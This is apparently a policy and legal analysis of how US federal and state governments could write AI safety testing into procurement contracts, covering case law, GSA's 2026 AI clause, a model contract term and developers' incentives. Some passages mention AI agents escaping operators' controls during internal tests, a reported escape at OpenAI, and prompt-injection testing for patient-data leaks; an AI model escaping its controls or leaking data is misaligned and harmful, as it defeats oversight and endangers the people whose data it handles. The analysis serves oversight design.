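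Under Johnson's order, the Labor Department introduced the Philadelphia Plan, which required bidders for federally funded construction contracts over $500,000 around Philadelphia to set goals for hiring minority workers in six trades. Contractors sued, and in 1971 a federal appeals court upheld the plan. It reasoned that excluding minority workers shrank the labor pool, which raised the cost of federal projects and delayed them.

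In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), Chrysler sued to stop officials from releasing reports it had filed about its hiring. The Supreme Court held that none of the statutes behind President Johnson's 1965 order against hiring discrimination by federal contractors authorized officials to disclose confidential business information. If a president ordered agencies to collect safety test results from AI developers, the agencies would probably face the same obstacle to publishing any trade secrets in those results. The simplest solution is for the developer to consent to publication in the contract.

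The other case, *Liberty Mutual Insurance Co. v. Friedman* (1981), concerned insurers that sold workers' compensation policies to federal contractors. The Labor Department treated the insurers as subcontractors, although they had never signed an anti-discrimination clause. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland, Virginia and nearby states, found the connection between the insurers' hiring and the government's costs too weak to justify this. Officials therefore can't bind Anthropic to a safety term just because a federal contractor uses Claude. Anthropic would have to accept the term, for example through a flow-down clause in a subcontract.

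Johnson's order lasted 59 years. President Trump revoked it in January 2025 and ordered a very different condition on diversity programs.

### Wage guidelines and striking workers

In November 1978 President Carter tried to slow inflation with voluntary limits on wages and prices. He asked companies to raise prices by half a percentage point less than they had recently, and wages by no more than 7 percent a year. A company with a federal contract worth more than $5 million had to certify that it was following the limits. If it did not comply, the government could terminate the contract and refuse to buy from it again. Officials expected the rule to cover about $50 billion of purchases.

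Labor unions challenged the program in *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. Kahn* (1979). The D.C. Circuit upheld it in an opinion by Chief Judge J. Skelly Wright, who found a "sufficiently close nexus" to economy and efficiency in federal buying. He reasoned that suppliers that held down their prices would charge the military less, since it negotiated most of its contracts, and that slower inflation would lower the price of the government's other purchases. Wright stressed that the decision did not give the president "a blank check". A dissenting judge replied that presidents could now pursue almost any goal by imagining some distant saving.

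*Kahn* supports the rule that a condition needs a plausible link to getting the government better or cheaper goods. A requirement that AI suppliers secure their models could pass this test, since a break-in at a federal agency is expensive.

President Clinton tested the rule in March 1995 by barring contracts of more than $100,000 with employers that permanently replaced striking workers. Congress had recently declined to ban the practice. Clinton argued that replacing strikers prolonged disputes and deprived contractors of their most experienced workers. The Justice Department advised that a procurement order is valid if it carries out the Procurement Act and is consistent with its specific provisions.

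In *Chamber of Commerce of U.S. v. Reich* (1996), the D.C. Circuit struck down President Clinton's order against federal contracting with companies that permanently replaced strikers. The order conflicted with the National Labor Relations Act, which lets employers hire permanent replacements. Because federal contractors employed about 26 million people, the order would in effect have changed national labor policy. The court also noted that if Clinton had this power, the next president could use it to require contractors to replace strikers.

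A contract condition can save the government money and still be unlawful if it conflicts with another federal statute. At present, few federal statutes could conflict with AI safety terms. But if Congress set a national standard for AI testing, developers could argue that a stricter contract term upset the balance Congress had chosen.

The D.C. Circuit has otherwise been lenient. In *UAW-Labor Employment and Training Corp. v. Chao* (2003), it upheld President George W. Bush's order that contractors post notices about workers' right not to join a union, while admitting that the link to efficiency might seem "attenuated". In 2009 a federal judge in Maryland upheld a requirement that contractors check workers' immigration status electronically. The judge required only a "reasonable and rational" explanation, not evidence that the rule would save money.

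### Vaccines, wages and major questions

In September 2021 President Biden ordered agencies to require COVID-19 vaccination for contractors' employees. The government argued that vaccinated workers would miss fewer days, so contracts would cost less and finish sooner. Several appeals courts rejected this argument, which resembled the government's defense in *Kahn*.

In the Sixth Circuit's *Kentucky v. Biden* (2023), Judge Joan Larsen held that the Procurement Act lets the president make federal contracting more efficient, but not the contractors. The president could simplify the way agencies buy, for example, but could not order suppliers to manage their staff better. She pointed to early uses of the Act, such as Eisenhower's orders on shared government cars and on new flags after Hawaii became a state. By her account, no president expressly cited the Act to regulate contractors before Carter.

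Judge Britt Grant read the Act similarly in the Eleventh Circuit's *Georgia v. President of the United States* (2022). She wrote that agencies may set "specific, output-related standards" for what they buy, but that nothing in the Act lets them set health standards for every supplier's workforce. She noted that Congress had passed separate laws when it wanted contractors to meet wage, pollution or cybersecurity standards.

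Grant also relied on the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, courts expect Congress to speak clearly before reading an old or general statute to give officials power over a matter of great economic and political significance. The Fifth Circuit (2022) blocked the mandate on the same ground, noting that the government's reading would let a president require contractors' employees to take vitamins and live in smoke-free homes. The Ninth Circuit upheld the mandate in *Mayes v. Biden* (2023) but later vacated that decision because the case had become moot.

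The reach of the major questions doctrine is still uncertain. When the Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs in February 2026, only three of the six justices in the majority relied on it.

Biden had also ordered contractors to pay at least $15 an hour, and this time the courts split more evenly. The Tenth Circuit (2024) upheld the order in a case about companies that run recreational trips on federal land. The Ninth Circuit's *Nebraska v. Su* (2024) rejected it, holding that the president can carry out only the Act's operative provisions, not its general statement of purpose. The judges added that the order failed even under the looser test. The Labor Department had estimated that the order would cost contractors $1.7 billion a year but had not quantified the savings.

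Three months later, the Fifth Circuit upheld the same wage order in *Texas v. Trump* (2025). Judge Irma Carrillo Ramirez asked whether the president had judged the order necessary to carry out the Act and whether it conflicted with any of the Act's provisions. She declined to assess whether the order would save money, which she considered a matter of policy. She also doubted that the major questions doctrine applies when the government acts as a buyer.

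| Appeals court | Vaccine mandate | $15 minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit | Blocked | Upheld |
| Sixth Circuit | Blocked | — |
| Ninth Circuit | Upheld, then vacated as moot | Rejected |
| Tenth Circuit | — | Upheld for recreation companies |
| Eleventh Circuit | Blocked | — |

The Supreme Court declined to settle the disagreement in January 2025, according to Cozen O'Connor's *Executive Order Rescindments Continue*. Trump revoked the wage order on 14 March, a day after his own Labor Department had defended its legality in court, as the National Law Review reported in *President Trump Ends $15-Per-Hour Contractor Minimum Wage Rate After Filing a Brief* (2025). He kept an older contractor minimum wage, then $13.30 an hour (Holland & Knight, 2025). Presidents of both parties evidently want to keep the power, even when they oppose a particular use of it.

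OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all headquartered in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit, so anyone drafting a safety condition for them should assume that a judge may apply the strict reading.

### Conditions that reach speech

The Constitution limits conditions even when Congress has clearly approved them. A 2003 law on HIV/AIDS programs abroad required funded groups to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some groups objected that this would make it harder to work with sex workers, and the Supreme Court ruled in their favor in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013). The government may decide what speech it funds, but it may not use the funding to control what recipients say outside the program. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that a group could not profess a belief while spending federal money and disown it the rest of the time.

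The 2013 case concerned grants, but the First Amendment protects contractors too. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Court held that a county could not end a trash hauler's contract in retaliation for his criticism of its officials. Anthropic relied on similar protection in 2026 when it challenged its designation as a supply chain risk.

The dispute over diversity programs shows how hard the legal limits can be to identify. Under Trump's January 2025 order, contractors and grant recipients must certify that they operate no diversity programs that violate federal anti-discrimination law. They must also agree that compliance is material to payment for purposes of the False Claims Act. The certification covers everything an organization does, including work the government doesn't fund.

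A federal judge in Maryland blocked the certification in February 2025 in a suit whose plaintiffs included a group of university diversity officers. The Fourth Circuit let it take effect during the appeal and threw out the injunction in February 2026. It reasoned that the text requires only compliance with existing law, which nobody has a First Amendment right to break. But in a suit by a nonprofit that trains women for construction jobs, a judge in Chicago found that the certification probably violated the First Amendment by reaching programs outside the grant. Tillipman reports that a more specific clause for contractors followed in 2026 and that the regime has led to litigation over what the government may demand as a condition of doing business.

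The Fourth Circuit's reasoning supports letting the government ask a company to certify that it obeys the law. An agency could ask OpenAI to certify that it complies with SB 53. Asking it to promise not to build "unsafe" models would be much riskier, because no existing law defines "unsafe" and the promise would cover every product the company makes.

Testing a model is conduct, so a duty to test raises fewer First Amendment problems than a duty to publish. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined contested categories such as hate speech. The government can more easily require a developer to report a fact, such as that a model completed 14 of 20 hacking tasks, than to give its opinion about which dangers matter most.

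An agency can also specify how its own copy of a model answers questions, because it is paying for those answers. OpenAI would have a much stronger objection to a contract that required it to change the answers ChatGPT gives the public. Courts have not settled whether a model's answers count as its developer's speech.

### Three safety terms

The easiest term to defend is one that requires a test of the model the agency is buying. If the Department of Veterans Affairs wants Gemini to summarize medical records, it could require an outside laboratory to check, before delivery, whether instructions hidden in a document can make the model reveal patients' information. Even Grant's narrow reading of the Procurement Act allows this, and the department doesn't need a presidential order to do it.

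The department would have more trouble requiring a test of whether Gemini could help a stranger make a biological weapon, because that test would protect the public but do little to protect the department's records. A laboratory that does classified weapons research could justify the test more easily.

A contract term requiring a company to test every model it makes is less closely related to the purchase. Suppose a president ordered agencies to buy only from developers that test all their models, including those used only internally. The president could argue that the same staff and computers often support all of a company's models, so an agent that escaped during an internal test might reach the servers holding an agency's data. The escape at OpenAI in July 2026 would be useful evidence.

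That argument would probably satisfy the D.C. Circuit, and perhaps the Fifth. It would fail under the Sixth Circuit's reasoning, because the order would be an attempt to improve the contractor. A developer could also compare the order to Clinton's order on strikers, which disqualified companies for conduct unrelated to their government work.

A narrower contract term would be legally safer. It could require tests only of models that run on the same systems as the agency's model, or that the developer used to build that model, and require the developer to report any model escape that reached those systems. This would still cover many of the internal models that worry safety researchers.

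A limit on training has the weakest link to what the government buys. An agency might refuse to buy from any company that trains a model with more than 10^27 computing operations. The agency would get no better product, and would probably get worse ones later. The president could borrow the argument from *Kahn* and say that preventing a catastrophe would save the government a great deal of money. But the dissenting judge warned about such distant savings, and a court would probably demand clear authority from Congress before letting a purchasing rule restrict an entire industry's research. Ramirez's doubt about applying the major questions doctrine to purchases would do little to help the president, since the limit would mostly affect models the government wasn't buying.

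The one simple exception is that an agency can forbid a developer from training on the agency's own data, because the developer receives that data only through the contract.

Congress could authorize all three terms. That would end the disputes about the Procurement Act and leave only constitutional objections, such as those based on free speech.

### When a state is the buyer

States can also put safety conditions in their contracts, but a federal law may prevent them from regulating the same subject. Courts then ask whether the state is acting as a buyer or as a regulator. Wisconsin, for example, imposed a three-year ban on state purchases from any company that had broken federal labor law three times within five years. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down the policy because the state was using its purchases to punish conduct that Congress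 had left to federal officials.

The Court reached the opposite result in the 1993 Boston Harbor case. A Massachusetts agency cleaning up the harbor required its contractors to accept a labor agreement that included a promise not to strike. The agency needed to finish the project on time, and a private developer might have demanded the same. The D.C. Circuit applied similar reasoning to the federal government in *Chao* and classified Bush's notice requirement as regulation because it covered federal procurement generally.

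A buyer also has limited control over what happens after a deal. In *South-Central Timber Development v. Wunnicke* (1984), Alaska required buyers of its timber to process it in the state before shipping it out. Four justices concluded that a state could not use a sale to control a separate downstream market. A state that tried to dictate how its AI supplier treated customers elsewhere might face a similar objection.

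These cases will matter more if Congress overrides state AI laws. In December 2025, Trump ordered officials to propose such a statute, but not to propose overriding state rules on governments' own buying and use of AI. If Congress followed that approach, California could probably still test the models it bought. Its legal case would be much weaker if it refused to buy from every developer that failed to test models sold elsewhere, as Wisconsin had refused to buy from companies that violated labor law.

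California has begun to use its purchasing to set conditions on AI vendors. After a 2023 order by Governor Newsom, the state issued guidelines that require vendors to disclose generative AI in their products and require agencies to assess the risks before buying. In March 2026 Newsom ordered officials to develop certifications in which vendors would describe their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and violations of civil rights. These conditions mostly concern harm to the people who use or encounter a product. Requiring a test for dangerous cyber abilities would be new, but the state could defend that requirement for any model with access to its computer systems.

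### Orders that need no contract

The federal government can also compel a company directly. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that Congress renews periodically, lets the president require companies to prioritize government orders and lets officials demand information about the country's industrial capacity. In October 2023 Biden issued an executive order that used the information power to make developers report on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including safety test results. The requirement applied even to companies that sold nothing to the government. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

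The Defense Production Act also has limits. In *Nebraska v. Su*, the Ninth Circuit noted that the Act's general wording resembles the Procurement Act's, and that it surely did not let presidents impose whatever industrial rules they want in the name of national security. A specific provision supports a duty to report information, but a duty to pause training would have to rest on the general wording. The Act's priority power suits a government that wants more of a product, so it would be an awkward basis for making developers slow down.

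Export controls work faster than contract conditions. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used them to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. Export control law exempts most such decisions from the usual public notice requirements and from ordinary court review, so a company has few ways to contest one quickly.

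An export restriction can keep a model off the market, and the government may then offer to lift it in exchange for safety commitments. Unless officials publish those commitments, outsiders can't check whether the company keeps them. A contract is slower and reaches only companies that want the government's business, but the developer sees the terms before accepting them and can take a dispute to court.

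## Writing a safety term into a government contract

In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA) published a draft contract clause for large language models. It published a revision in June and received more than 75 comments over the summer. Covington's *Inside Government Contracts* reports that GSA announced the final text on 28 September and that it took effect on 19 October. Because GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, contracting officers can use it before formal rulemaking and may add it to existing contracts.

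GSA narrowed the clause between March and June. The March draft was titled "Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems". The June title, as Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) note in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, refers only to safeguarding data within those systems.

The March draft would also have covered contractors that merely used AI in their work. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), whose members sell to the government, warned that this would drive away vendors and raise prices. The final clause applies only when the government buys a language model, or a product in which one is a material feature, and government data passes through it.

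The table compares GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), with the final clause. Details of the final clause come mainly from Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) and the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

| Provision | March draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Government testing | Automated tests at any time | Automated tests, including for safety |
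| Weaker safeguards | Notice within seven days | Notice within seven days |
| 72-hour reports | Security incidents | Material violations of the clause |
| Successor models | 30 days' access before a major change, 15 before a minor one | Access to the successor |
| Documentation | System cards, test methods, known limitations | Documents and test methods on request |
| Flow-down | Contractor answers for every AI provider | Subcontractors that handle government data |
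| Decommissioning costs | No cap | At most 25 percent of the affected order |
| "Unbiased AI principles" | Truthfulness and political neutrality | "Reasonable efforts" at accuracy |
| Refusals | None based on company policy | Clause overrides conflicting company policies |

### Provisions that can make a model safer

The government's right to test adds the most to safety. Under the March draft, an agency could run its own benchmarks on the system its staff used, and the contractor had to supply the tools to do so. The agency could keep the benchmarks secret, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass them.

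But these tests happen after delivery, with the product's safeguards on. They could show the Department of Veterans Affairs that Gemini leaks medical records, but they would reveal little about its abilities without those safeguards, and nothing about models Google uses only internally. The clause also doesn't require agencies to run any tests, and Tillipman points out that agencies generally lack the expertise and test environments to assess a frontier model's cyber abilities.

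If a test goes badly, the agency can stop using the model. The June draft allowed a suspension only until the contractor had dealt with the problem, whereas the final clause allows one "at any time". This lets the agency respond faster to danger, but it also lets officials suspend a model for reasons unrelated to its performance.

The seven-day notice helps a little. A contractor must tell the agency about a material change that weakens safety guardrails, increases bias or makes the model less truthful. The March draft required the notice to describe the purpose of the change, how the contractor had evaluated it and any new limitations. An agency could learn that a new version of ChatGPT was easier to trick into running malicious code. But the notice might arrive a week after staff had started using that version, and the contractor decides which changes are material.

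Access to successor models could close that gap. The March draft required "reasonable effort" to let the agency use the old and new models side by side before the old one was withdrawn. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends this structure to private buyers because it connects a promised right to something the buyer can test. GSA mainly wanted to keep agencies' work running without interruption, but an agency could use that overlap to repeat its safety tests.

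The documentation duty helps only modestly. It covers system cards, in which developers describe a model's abilities, tests and limits. The March draft required only "existing commercial documentation", so a contractor that had never tested for a danger would have had nothing to hand over about it. The June revision added that contractors need not disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

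The March draft also let the parties to a single order revise several parts of the clause, including the notice and successor-access terms, so an agency in a hurry could have given up those terms in negotiation without telling anyone.

### Provisions that mostly protect government data

GSA designed the 72-hour reporting duty around information security rather than AI incidents in general. The March draft used a definition from a federal statute, which roughly defines an incident as an event that endangers information or a computer system. The draft required contractors to send daily updates until they had resolved the incident and to keep the logs for at least 90 days. The final clause requires notice of a material violation of the clause itself. If AI agents escaped from a test at OpenAI and attacked another company without touching government data, OpenAI would probably have nothing to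 report under that clause.

The June revision changed flow-down the most, sorting suppliers into developers, operators, integrators and service providers, each with its own duties. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) observed in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that these duties would reach companies with no part in the main contract. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, called the duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, who may have no dealings with the people who download their work. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews argued, "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

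GSA largely accepted that principle, and the final clause binds subcontractors only if they handle government data. The main contractor must use "best efforts" in vetting them. Limiting the clause to companies that handle the data makes sense for protecting data but works poorly for safety. If a contractor runs Claude for an agency on computers that Anthropic can't see, Anthropic may fall outside the clause, although it knows far more than the contractor about what Claude can do. A safety duty should therefore bind the model's developer even if the developer never handles government data.

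The cap on decommissioning costs, the costs of removing a system after the agency terminates the contract for cause, has little to do with safety or data. In the March draft, the contractor owed these costs, without limit, only for breaking the "unbiased AI principles", so a contractor whose model failed a security test did not owe them. The June revision added a cap, written notice and a chance to fix the problem first. On a $20 million order, the final cap would limit the contractor's liability to $5 million.

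### Political neutrality and refusals

In the March draft, the "unbiased AI principles" from the president's order against "woke AI" required models to be truthful and to avoid "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". The June revision removed the reference to diversity but kept the principles. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with serious objections to the June text. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy & Technology, both civil liberties groups, also raised the principles as a key concern in a joint letter.

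GSA then cut the list. Contractors must now use reasonable efforts to make a model accurate, objective and open about uncertainty. That helps safety a little, since officials who rely on a model need to know when its answers are uncertain. But the government may still test for "unsolicited ideological content". EFF's legal director, Corynne McSherry, objects in Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’*, that this phrase could mean very different things to different people. CDT's Quinn Anex-Ries thinks the shorter text leaves less room for political abuse, though an official could still use it to pressure a vendor.

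The March draft would have made models less safe by barring them from refusing requests because of the contractor's or developer's "discretionary policies". Developers would not have had to retrain their models, but they might have had to switch off separate filters, such as one that blocked requests for malware. The draft also included a license to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose", wording close to what the Pentagon has demanded of developers.

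The June revision dropped that license and limited the government to the purposes of the contract and the model's commercially available features, so a developer can argue that its usual safeguards come with the product. But the final clause takes precedence over any conflicting company policy or terms of service. A developer that wants to keep a safeguard should therefore have it written into the order.

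### Three routes to a condition of sale

GSA's clause contains no test of dangerous abilities that a model must pass before the government buys it. Tillipman describes three ways in which such a condition could arise, starting with the most formal and visible:

1. Congress could pass a statute telling agencies what they may buy, as it did for accessible technology.
2. The president could issue an order, which officials would translate into budget office memoranda, class deviations and contract clauses. The "unbiased AI" terms took this route.
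3. An agency could act informally, with no new rule. It might give credit for safety testing when it compares bids, or consider testing when it decides whether a bidder is capable of doing the work.

On the informal route, an agency has to choose between making safety a pass/fail requirement and awarding points for it. Suppose it scores bids out of 100, with 50 points for the quality of the model's work, 30 for price and 20 for evidence of outside testing. A developer whose model the government has evaluated gets all 20 testing points, while one with only its own test reports gets 5. The second developer can still win if it scores more than 15 points higher on quality and price combined. If outside testing were a pass/fail requirement, the second developer would be excluded whatever its quality and price.

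Making safety testing a minimum requirement for bidders gives more certainty, but the agency must be able to show that it needs the restriction, and it may be left with one bidder or none. Giving bidders extra points for testing is easier to defend, but a developer can make up for skipping the tests by cutting its price. If the winner earned its points by promising to submit future models for testing, the agency must copy that promise into the contract, or it may have paid for a plan that it cannot enforce.

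### How a voluntary test could become compulsory

The June 2026 executive order on frontier models shows how the informal route could work. The draft asked developers to volunteer up to 90 days of early access to their models, but Trump cut this to 30 days after people in the technology industry objected, including his former AI adviser David Sacks. The order says explicitly that it creates no licensing requirement.

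The order also tells officials to develop classified benchmarks for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency makes that decision and can do so without a developer's request. The threshold appears to concern cyber abilities, but its level is secret. Developers see the government's assessments only "as appropriate", and the order gives them no right to challenge the result in court. In early November officials were still refusing to release information about the wider framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

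Suppose an agency wants a model that can find flaws in the software running the power grid. Its staff can't judge the model's cyber abilities, so they give extra points to bidders that went through the government's evaluation process. A developer that skipped it loses the bid and takes part the next time. Once every serious bidder takes part, the agency can make the evaluation a requirement without reducing competition. Companies that build products on these models start to ask for the same evaluation, because they sell to the government too.

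Tillipman stresses that the order would never have compelled anyone. A losing bidder could challenge the scoring rules in the solicitation, but probably not the secret benchmark behind them. She adds that "covered" is a warning about a model's abilities, so a buyer who treated it as proof of safety would have misread it.

### Reviewing safety before the award

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed in May 2026 that the government require a safety review before it awards a contract. At that stage, a developer has a reason to cooperate because it wants the sale. A year later, the agency may depend on the model and be reluctant to suspend it.

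Dozens of agencies may buy the same model, so a separate review for every purchase would be wasteful. Tillipman proposes that CAISI publish a common method and that accredited outside assessors carry out the tests. The National Security Agency would contribute its knowledge of threats through a confidential annex. Agencies could then rely on one review, much as they share security reviews under FedRAMP. Developers and courts could see the standard without seeing the test questions.

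Even a good review goes out of date, because the developer may replace the model within months. The contract therefore needs its own requirement in addition to the one that applies before the award.

### A model term

The following term is for an agency that buys a frontier model through a contractor. The periods are illustrative.

1. Before delivery, the contractor shall give the assessor named in Annex A 30 days of access to the model that the agency will use, and to a version that does not refuse requests. The assessor shall run the tests in Annex A and send the full results to the agency and the contractor on the same day. The agency may update Annex A twice a year.
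2. The contractor shall not replace the model, or weaken a safeguard in Annex B, until the assessor has repeated the tests. It may install an urgent security fix first if it tells the agency within 24 hours.
3. The contractor shall tell the agency within 72 hours of discovering that an AI model has acted outside its operator's controls on any system that also serves the agency. It shall keep the logs for two years.
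4. The contractor shall obtain the same commitments in writing from the model's developer, whether or not the developer handles government data.
5. Nothing in this contract requires anyone to weaken a safeguard in Annex B, and no order may waive this term.
6. With each invoice, a senior executive of the contractor shall certify compliance with parts 1 to 4 or list every failure. Compliance is material to payment. The agency shall not pay for the use of a model while a required test is overdue.

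Part 1 moves testing ahead of use and stops the contractor from filtering the results. The contract must explicitly include the power to update the annex because the standard terms for commercial purchases allow changes only if both sides agree. It should also specify who pays if new tests cost more.

Part 2 requires a test before a change, instead of GSA's notice afterward. The exception keeps this test from delaying security fixes, because such delays would be dangerous.

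Part 3 applies when a model misbehaves, even if no government data leaks. It covers only systems that also serve the agency, to keep the term closely linked to the purchase, so it would not apply to a model's escape on entirely separate computers.

Part 4 covers the developer, which GSA's final clause may not. A contractor that can't get these commitments from one developer would have to offer another developer's model.

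Part 5 prevents an agency from using the contract to remove safeguards or from quietly dropping the tests in a single order. It protects only the safeguards in Annex B, so the parties would still have to negotiate over other company policies.

Part 6 lets the contractor admit a failure without committing fraud, though the contractor would lose payment for the period.

### Enforcing it

If stopping payment doesn't work, the agency can terminate the contract for cause, and officials who judge the company's later bids can consider the termination. If the company has lied, the government can also sue under the False Claims Act. Under the Act, a company acts "knowingly" if it knows that a claim is false, deliberately avoids finding out or recklessly disregards the truth. An executive who certified the tests without asking whether anyone had run them could meet that standard.

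The False Claims Act also applies to anyone who causes someone else to submit a false claim. If a developer falsely told the contractor that it had reported every incident, and the contractor repeated this to the government when it submitted an invoice, the developer could be liable even though it had sent the government nothing. This is a good reason to get the developer's commitments in writing.

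In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), a clinic had billed the Medicaid health program for counseling by staff who lacked the required licenses and supervision. The Supreme Court held that such a bill can be fraudulent, but that calling a requirement "material" in a contract or regulation does not settle whether it is. If the government knows about a violation and pays in full anyway, that is strong evidence that the requirement was not material. An agency that knowingly paid in full despite a missed test would therefore weaken any later fraud case, so part 6 stops payment automatically.

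Damages are another difficulty because they depend on the government's loss. A contractor could argue that an untested model worked well, so the government lost nothing. The contract should therefore price the tests separately. If the agency paid $1 million for testing that never happened, the loss would be at least $1 million and the tripled damages at least $3 million. That is still a small sum for a large developer, though a fraud finding could also lead to debarment.

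Whistleblowers make the False Claims Act more useful than its damages suggest, because a developer's own engineers are the people most likely to know that someone skipped a test. In 2022 the rocket maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle allegations that it had misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity terms in federal contracts. Brian Markus, the former employee who brought the case, received $2.61 million. But the Justice Department can take over a whistleblower's suit and ask the judge to dismiss it, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources* (2023). An administration that lost interest in a safety term could therefore ignore breaches and also try to end a private suit over them.

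## How much bargaining power the government has, and what earlier conditions achieved

A safety term in a contract binds only a developer that signs it, and a developer will sign only if the value of the government's business outweighs the burden of the term. OpenAI and Anthropic each probably get less than 3 percent of their revenue from direct federal sales, and perhaps less than 1 percent. Even so, earlier purchasing conditions changed some industries in which the government was a minor customer.

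### What the government spends on AI

The federal government committed about $793 billion to contracts in fiscal 2025, according to *A Snapshot of Government-Wide Contracting for FY 2025* (2026), a dashboard from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. Political Wire's *Federal Contract Spending Set to Hit Record* (2026) reported that the fiscal 2026 total was on course to pass $1 trillion.

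Estimates of federal AI spending depend on whether they count the potential value of contracts or the money agencies commit. IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026* puts the potential value of the Defense Department's AI contracts at $90.7 billion, or 98.9 percent of the federal total. Potential value is the most an agency could spend over a contract's life, including options it may never use. GovWin IQ's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025) found that agencies committed $5.6 billion over three fiscal years, or less than $2 billion a year.

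Much of this money goes to contractors that build systems around other companies' models. The ten largest defense AI awards of fiscal 2025 had a combined value of $38.3 billion (Host, 2025, *5 Biggest Defense AI Contracts in FY 2025*). By July 2025 the Pentagon had also signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, but each was capped at $200 million. The Pentagon committed only about $2 million to OpenAI at signing.

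Civilian agencies pay even less. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots for $1 per agency for a year through OneGov, a program in which GSA negotiates prices for the whole government. Google charged 47 cents and xAI 42 cents. *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B* (Robles, 2026) reports that by August 2026 GSA claimed savings of more than $1.6 billion from OneGov as a whole and had extended some of the deals.

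An agency that pays $1 can't punish a developer by withholding payment. It still has some bargaining power because it controls access to federal employees, and the developer wants them to get used to its product. More than 70 percent of staff at the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, already use language models (Jamison 2026, *OPM to Expand AI Use Following OneGov OpenAI Agreement*). The office has four AI tools, so it could drop one fairly easily. An agency with a single supplier loses this bargaining power once its staff depend on the product, unless it can switch suppliers at renewal.

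### What the business is worth to a developer

Anthropic's federal business is the easiest to measure because its executives described it in court. In early 2026 the Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contract and designated the company a supply chain risk after a dispute over limits on military use. According to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales*, the executives had expected more than $500 million in recurring public-sector revenue in 2026, including more than $150 million tied to the Defense Department.

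Anthropic's revenue was then running at about $19 billion a year, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026). The public sector's $500 million would have been about 2.6 percent of that, and the Defense Department's share 0.8 percent. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) put the annual rate at $81 billion by the end of October, and the same $500 million would have been 0.6 percent of that.

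OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). If the Pentagon had spent its full $200 million on OpenAI in one year, that would have been 0.4 percent of this revenue. In 1968, the government was still buying 37 percent of chip manufacturers' integrated circuits, even though the manufacturers were already able to turn it down.

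The government gets more bargaining power from its influence over a developer's other customers. Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, told the court that the company could lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and others that depend on the Pentagon. He estimated that the government's actions could cost "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026. If he meant $2 billion to $5 billion, the loss would equal 11 to 26 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue at the time. Anthropic also lost business from customers with no obvious link to defense. One financial technology company halved a $10 million contract because of the dispute.

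These forecasts came from executives who were asking a judge for urgent relief and had good reason to stress the worst case. Anthropic's annual revenue rate more than quadrupled over the next eight months. The number of customers spending at least $1 million a year more than doubled after February, according to Quartz. Anthropic might have grown even faster without the dispute, and it still warned of "material revenue losses" in its stock market prospectus (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026).

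A developer that declines a contract with a testing clause would lose the federal sale, and perhaps some sales to contractors that need a model for federal work. A designation that frightens other customers would cause larger losses.

### When a company would accept a term

A developer that cared only about money would accept a term if

m × (F + L) > C + D

F is the developer's yearly revenue from the government, L is the yearly revenue it would lose from other customers by refusing, and m is the share of each dollar of sales left after the cost of serving the customer. C is the yearly cost of complying, and D is the profit lost to any delay.

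Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $81 billion, including $500 million from the government, and m is one half. Refusing would cost it $250 million in profit if it lost only the federal sales, or $1.25 billion if it also lost $2 billion in sales to federal contractors. If a new model would raise revenue by 10 percent, each month of delay would cost about $340 million in profit. The table applies these figures to three terms, assuming tests and reports cost $20 million.

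| Term | Yearly cost | Only federal sales at stake | Contractors' business also at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside tests and incident reports, no delay | $20 million | Accept | Accept |
| One release delayed by a month | $340 million | Refuse | Accept |
| One release delayed by six months | $2 billion | Refuse | Refuse |

Delay matters far more than the price of testing. If the developer released four models a year and had to hold each one for a month, the cost would be about $1.35 billion, and the developer would refuse the condition even if it stood to lose the contractors' business. The drafter can reduce the cost by letting the outside assessor work while the developer is still running its own tests. A 30-day access period that overlaps with the developer's normal preparation might not delay the release at all.

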